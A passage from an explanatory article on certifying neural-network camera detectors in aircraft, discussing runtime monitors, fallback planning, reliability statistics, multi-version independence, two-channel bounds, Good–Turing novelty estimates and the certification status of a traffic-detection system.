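Designers can also make the system slower to resume using the detector than to reject it, for example by requiring five seconds of good pictures before the detector guides the aircraft again. Resuming may still be unsafe, because the monitor can stop rejecting pictures while the danger remains. Suppose something misleads the network on one approach in 1,000, and the monitor then rejects half of the pictures, compared with one in 100 normally. A single rejection raises the chance that something is wrong from 0.1 per cent to about 5 per cent. If the pictures were independent, six accepted ones would bring it back below 0.1 per cent. But those six arrive in 0.6 seconds, during which the view barely changes, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to six.

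The strict alternative is to lock the component out until the flight ends, as Airbus did with oscillating angle-of-attack units after the Qantas accident. That suits an aircraft with two other units. But if a camera-based detector has no equal substitute, one passing shower would disable it for the rest of the flight. A reasonable compromise might be to lock the detector out for the current approach and allow it on the next one only after its position estimates have agreed with an independent source for some time.

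False alarms also use up the fuel or battery power that the fallback needs. Suppose the turboprop carries enough fuel for two go-arounds and a diversion, and one approach in 50 ends in an unnecessary go-around. Two in a row would happen once in 2,500 flights if they were independent. But if the snow at that airport caused the first, it will probably cause the second too, and the crew will then have to divert even though the detector was right both times. An air taxi that hovers after each false alarm drains its battery, and may have too little charge left to hover when someone really is standing on the pad.

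### Planning so that a way out remains

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) describes a way to plan the fallback before anything goes wrong. It uses model predictive control, in which a computer plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Each time, the computer makes two plans. One continues the task using the camera, and the other reaches a set of safe states, called a recovery set, using only sensors that don't depend on the network. Both plans start with the same command, so if the monitor raises an alarm one step later, the aircraft has already begun the recovery plan. Unlike the switching condition in runtime assurance, which determines when the fallback must take over, this planner changes the normal flight so that the fallback stays reachable.

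In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road where it must not land. It kept the landing area on the near side within reach, slowed down, and crossed only once it had found a plan that would get it to the far side without the camera. A planner that looked for an escape only after the camera failed came down on the road. In another simulation, the drone was about to land when its vision failed. It climbed away, while a planner that assumed reliable vision crashed. Both simulations used simplified drones moving in two dimensions and a monitor that detected failures perfectly.

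Sinha and colleagues tested a realistic monitor on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. The aircraft's network had learned from 40,000 pictures taken on clear mornings, and the tests added rain, snow and darkness. The aircraft had to stay within 6 metres of the centreline, and its fallback was to brake to a stop. The team used 100 runs to set the alarm threshold and 900 others to test it. With the permitted risk set at 10 per cent, the aircraft never crossed the 6-metre limit. More than 80 per cent of the stops prevented a failure, and the rest were unnecessary.

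The guarantee comes from conformal prediction, the counting method that also enlarges the runway boxes. It requires at least 20 recorded failures to limit missed faults to 5 per cent, and 100,000 to limit them to one in 100,000. The recorded runs must also come from the same range of environments as the later flights. If they don't, the guarantee weakens, and Sinha and colleagues say the loss can't be tightly bounded without further assumptions.

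An unanticipated condition breaks that requirement, but it affects the planner and the monitor differently. The planner can keep an escape within reach without information about how the camera might fail. The monitor has to detect the failure, and its threshold comes from failures in rain and snow. If it misses a failure caused by the solar park, the aircraft won't use the escape plan.

The planner assumes that the sensors used for the escape are always right, that the engineers know a recovery set, and that disturbances such as wind stay within a stated limit. It also starts from the position supplied by the network, allowing for an error of 1.3 metres in the taxiing test. If the error grows beyond that before the alarm, the planned escape starts from the wrong place. This matters little for an aircraft that only has to brake, but a good deal for a drone beside a road. After an alarm, the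 method does not allow a return to normal operation.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* proposes keeping several fallbacks ready. This makes it more likely that the aircraft will have a safe one available in the time left, as long as no single cause can rule them all out.

A taxiing aircraft can nearly always stop. On an approach, the recovery set is a climb clear of the ground, and at some point before touchdown the aircraft can no longer reach it. Engineers could therefore set a minimum height below which the aircraft must not rely on the camera alone. With the automatic go-around in the example, that height is about 10 metres plus a margin. With a pilot who responds at once to an obvious failure, it is 27 metres. If the pilot gets no alarm and needs 49 seconds to notice a false reading, it rises to 177 metres, and the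 turboprop could use its detector alone for only the first 33 of the 83 seconds.

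## Whether the residual risk can be given a number

A minimum height limits how long the turboprop depends on its detector, but regulators set safety targets as rates per flight hour. Anyone who claims the aircraft meets such a target has to estimate the risk from conditions missing from the domain description.

### Listed and unlisted conditions

Engineers can apply the risk formula twice, once to conditions in the domain model and once to conditions missing from it, and add the results:

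total risk = (λ × e × m) for listed conditions + (λ × e × m) for unlisted conditions

As before, λ is the rate of such conditions per flight hour, and e is the chance that the detector is dangerously wrong in them. The symbol m replaces the bracketed term (1 − d) × h + d × b and is the chance that the monitor and the fallback fail to prevent an accident.

Suppose, using made-up values, that the turboprop meets a difficult but listed condition once in 10 hours, and the detector is dangerously wrong in 1 of 100 such cases. The turboprop meets an unlisted condition once in 10,000 hours. The detector is dangerously wrong in 1 of 10 of those cases, and the monitor catches none of these errors. As in the first example, 1 in 10 accepted errors ends in an accident, and the fallback fails once in 1,000 uses. The table gives the risk in accidents per million flight hours.

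| Listed errors caught | Risk from listed conditions | Risk from unlisted conditions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10.9 | 1.0 | 11.9 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 99.9% | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Raising detection from 90 to 99 per cent removes three-quarters of the total risk, so better monitors are well worth having. But even perfect detection of listed errors would not change the third column.

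A monitor may still catch some unlisted errors. If it also caught 90 per cent of these, their contribution would fall from 1.0 to 0.11. The estimate therefore varies ninefold depending on a detection rate that nobody can measure in advance.

The product λ × e is the rate at which unlisted conditions produce dangerously wrong boxes. Engineers can in principle count those boxes in flight, so they don't need separate values for λ and e.

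### How many hours without a failure

If dangerous errors occur at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is exp(−r × n). This chance falls to 5 per cent when r × n is about 3. So after n hours without a dangerous error, engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

In the table, each of ten test aircraft flies 1,000 hours a year, and each of a thousand aircraft in service flies 3,000.

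| Rate to show, per hour | Hours without an event | Ten test aircraft | A thousand in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 9 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 30 years | 5 weeks |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,000 years | 10 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 300,000 years | 1,000 years |

One dangerous error along the way would raise the 30 million hours to about 47 million. Strictly, retraining the network starts the count again.

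Butler and Finelli, at NASA, did a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) for software with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and a single failure is too little data for a reliable estimate.

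They also considered whether engineers could save time by extrapolating from the faults they fix. In one experimental program, removing six faults reduced the failure rate from 98 per cent of inputs to less than one in a thousand. If that trend continued, the program would be good enough after 23 fixes. But finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that the required reliability is often near or beyond the state of the art, and that demonstrating it is more often the obstacle than achieving it. A record without failures proves little about future reliability. By a Bayesian calculation, an engineer who initially treats all failure rates as equally plausible, and then sees a million hours without a failure, should give only even odds to another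 million hours without one. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest".

Flight hours have one advantage over every other kind of evidence in this field, which is that ordinary flights encounter unlisted conditions at their natural frequency, including solar parks even if no engineer has thought of them. Simulated hours cover only the conditions that somebody put into the simulator.

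### Multiplying two modest figures

If testing can support a failure rate of about one in 10,000 but not one in 100 million, engineers might build two detectors and multiply their rates. The multiplication is valid only if the detectors fail independently.

Butler and Finelli show how much depends on that condition. They consider three programs that vote on each answer, each failing once in a million runs. At one run a second, independence gives a failure rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, the rate could be anywhere between zero and about 10⁻², and no practical test can show whether the programs fail independently. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours and the true rate of joint failures is 10⁻⁷ per hour. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would claim a failure rate about 300 times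 lower than the true one.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the independence assumption in a setting where failures were common enough to count. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before the experiment, and then all 27 ran on the same million cases.

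The programs were good; six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million cases. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 cases. This happened on 1,255, and eight programs failed together on two of those.

In the published counts, both programs in a pair failed on about 13 cases in a million, averaged over all possible pairs. That rate is about 50 times lower than for one program alone, but about 36 times higher than it would be if the programs failed independently. A second channel can therefore be worth adding even when nobody can justify multiplying the two failure rates.

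One of the shared faults closely resembles a gap in an ODD. The programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer, working separately, forgot the 180-degree case. The specification did not cause the omission, since an earlier project had already exposed its ambiguities. The version by the most experienced real-time programmer also contained several faults that other versions shared.

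Knight and Leveson say that their result may not extend to other applications, and most of their programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degree courses. Supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Although the result doesn't measure how often two neural networks would fail together, it is strong evidence that engineers have to demonstrate independence and can't assume it from separate development. The need is greater for two detectors that learned from the same airports, because they have more in common than two students who worked separately.

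### A second channel that may be perfect

Multiplication is sound in one case. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a complex channel A, which sometimes fails, and a channel B so simple that it may be perfect, meaning it never fails in a way that matters, however long it runs. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has one protection system with about 100,000 lines of code and another that is hard-wired and much simpler. Either can shut down the reactor.

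Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a given demand, which is an occasion when the system has to act. Let p_B be the probability that B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the harsh assumption that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The system can then fail only if A fails and B is imperfect, so

probability of system failure ≤ p_A × p_B

The probabilities can be multiplied here because whether B is perfect does not vary from one demand to the next. If A fails on a demand, that demand was probably a hard one, and another fallible channel would be more likely to fail on it too. But the difficulty of a demand is no evidence of whether B contains a fault.

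In practice, assessors only have opinions about p_A and p_B, and a doubt about the requirements affects both. Littlewood and Rushby put such doubts into a separate term, C, for causes that would defeat both channels:

probability of system failure ≤ C + p_A × p_B

Their example uses 10⁻³ for p_A, 10⁻² for p_B (the chance that B is imperfect) and 10⁻⁵ for C. The bound is 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻², or about 2 × 10⁻⁵ per demand. If better engineering reduced p_A and p_B to 10⁻⁴ each, their product would fall a thousandfold to 10⁻⁸, but C would keep the total slightly above 10⁻⁵. British assessors often refuse to accept any claim below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, however good the supporting evidence, which in effect sets a minimum for C.

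Later researchers, including Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, have looked for ways to handle the dependence between an assessor's opinions. One approach is to multiply the claimed bounds and add the doubts. An assessor who is 95 per cent sure that p_A is below 10⁻⁴, and 90 per cent sure that p_B is too, can be 85 per cent sure that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. The remaining 15 per cent doubt is large for an aircraft.

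### Perfect relative to an incomplete list

Littlewood and Rushby extend the bound to an aircraft system whose output a simple monitor checks. Its rate of undetected failures is at most

M + F × P

where M is the failure rate from parts that the system and the monitor share, such as a sensor, F is the system's own failure rate, and P is the probability that the monitor is imperfect. If the turboprop's detector makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and P is one in 1,000, the product is 10⁻⁶ per hour.

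Engineers could prove mathematically that the ODD monitor's code correctly compares six numbers with fixed limits, but the proof would cover only those limits, so it would not by itself justify a small P. In Littlewood and Rushby's definition, a perfect monitor detects every dangerous failure, including those its designers forgot to specify. If the aircraft will ever approach an airport where a solar park misleads the detector, the ODD monitor is certainly imperfect. P is then 1, and the bound returns to 10⁻³ per hour, as if there were no monitor.

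The engineers could keep P small by defining perfection as agreement with the written limits, and cover possible omissions with a separate term like C. This is legitimate, but the result then depends mostly on the new term, and the formula provides no way to choose its value. The shared-omission argument therefore still applies, because someone has to guess that value.

Littlewood and Rushby say that the match between a monitored property and the event it should reveal has to be measured as reliability rather than perfection, because the match is better on some demands than on others. The turboprop's engineers then have two fallible channels again and can't simply multiply their failure probabilities.

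According to an accident report, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls on 12 May 1997 when their main instrument displays went blank for a while. A monitor had triggered an automatic reset because it treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, and the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor did what its specification required, but the specification did not account for a stalled aircraft.

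They propose monitoring properties from the safety case, the structured argument that the whole aircraft is safe, instead of the component's own requirements. For the turboprop, such a property might be that the aircraft stays within a set distance of the surveyed approach path. A solar park can't make that check irrelevant, which brings the argument back to runtime assurance. This makes the claim of perfection more plausible, but M must still account for errors in the position source, and the fallback needs its own evidence.

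### Conditions that have appeared only once

Engineers can also estimate how often new conditions are still turning up. The method takes its name from the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Suppose the operator examines 10,000 flights, sorts every unusual condition into kinds, and finds 12 kinds that appeared exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next flight brings a kind nobody has seen is

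kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of flights = 12 ÷ 10,000 = 0.12 per cent

Of the 10,000 flights in the record, 12 had a condition that occurred in no other flight, so each of those 12 would have introduced a new condition if it had come last.

The estimate can distinguish the two imaginary fleets in Koopman's argument. After 100,000 hours, the fleet with ten kinds of surprise has met each kind about ten times. Almost certainly, none has appeared only once, so the estimate is close to zero. The fleet with 10,000 kinds has met about 99 of them exactly once, so the estimate is about one new kind every 1,000 hours. This correctly indicates that fixing the known problems has barely helped.

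If the turboprop's flights last an hour and a half, 0.12 per cent per flight is about 8 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. If λ has this value, e × m must be below about 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ to keep the risk below 10⁻⁷. Designers of limits and fallbacks can use this target to see how much protection they need without having to name the conditions.

Three assumptions support the figure, and each can fail:

- The next flight has to resemble the recorded ones. If all 10,000 took place between April and September, the estimate excludes snow.
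- Somebody has to notice each condition. If the aircraft records only position and attitude, no solar park ever appears in the count, and the estimate could be zero because the record is blind.
- The sorting has to be consistent. An analyst who files solar parks and greenhouses together under "reflective structures" will get a different count from one who separates them.

Chance matters as well, since a count of 12 could easily have been 7 or 18.

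The estimate also measures frequency, not severity. All 12 kinds might be new hangars and fairgrounds that the detector handles well. A condition that occurs once in a million flights and always causes a crash hardly changes the estimate, yet with flights of an hour and a half it would add 7 × 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour, several times the target for hazardous failures. Multiplying λ by the error rate on past novelties would not solve this, because a few harmless novelties are weak evidence about the worst one still to come.

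### What a fleet in service can add

Service experience can improve several of these figures. In the continuous safety assessment that EASA expects, applicants use data recorded in flight to check whether the assumptions behind the approval still hold. Engineers can add newly found conditions to the domain model, and the risk from those conditions then counts as listed rather than unlisted. Hours without a dangerous error lower the upper limit on λ × e, and a rising count of novelties can show that the environment is changing.

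The drawback is that this evidence can be collected only after people have flown with the system. A fleet can avoid some of this exposure by running the detector in the background while the autopilot follows a radio landing aid. On every approach, the computer compares the detector's position with the radio aid's, so it can record the detector's errors without letting them affect the flight path. However, this evidence comes only from airports with a radio aid. The detector would be most useful at airports without one, where the surroundings may differ.

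An early test of the approach is a system developed by the Swiss company Daedalean that uses cameras and a neural network to warn pilots of other aircraft. Certification of the aeroplane version, PilotEye, has been delayed repeatedly. Hughes (2023) reported in May 2023, in *The AI co-pilots set to feature on general aviation aircraft first*, that the avionics maker Avidyne was aiming for certification that year. Warwick later gave the date as early 2025 in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*. By June 2025, the FAA and EASA had completed two of four planned audits, and AIN (2025) expected approval by the end of the year.

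In October 2025, AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, described certification as still in progress. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, said an AI-based traffic detection system could be certified early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment once in service. He presumably meant the same product. None of these reports mentions an approval. Even if the approval came on time, owners have had less than a year to build up flight hours under it.

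Suppose 500 light aircraft each fly 200 hours a year with such a system. After one year without a dangerous miss, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour on the rate of such misses, and after three years the bound falls to 10⁻⁵. But misses are hardest to count in the encounters where pilots most need help. A computer can compare the system's warnings with the radio signals that many aircraft transmit. AOPA's example of the system's value is a glider that transmits nothing. If the network misses that glider and the pilot doesn't see it either, the flight goes into the record as uneventful unless the two aircraft collide.

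### Functions that need less evidence

However, most learned components don't need a figure of one in a billion. The traffic system's developers are seeking approval at level C, the grade for items whose failure would have major but not hazardous effects. The system supplements the pilot's own lookout and existing traffic warnings. To show a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the developers would need 300,000 hours without an event. For a minor failure, at 10⁻³ per hour, they would need only 3,000 hours, which is within reach of a test programme.

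EASA told the Asia-Pacific authorities in September 2026 that the effort should match both the safety risk and how far people rely on the system. The agency's 2024 concept paper has a chapter on adjusting the paper's objectives to the level of risk. For a detector that only draws a box on a display, engineers could therefore leave the probability of unlisted conditions uncertain by a factor of ten and still make a reasonable case for its safety.

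The reply is correct as arithmetic, but it relies on the function staying minor in practice. In its paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA also warns that people may trust such systems too much and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. Suppose pilots initially catch 99 out of 100 wrong boxes by looking out of the window, but catch only 90 after several hundred faultless approaches. The chance that a wrong box goes unnoticed rises from 1 to 10 per cent, so the risk from wrong boxes increases tenfold, even though the detector, its ODD and the airport's surroundings have not changed. Continuous safety assessment would need to record the pilots' behaviour as well as the network's errors.
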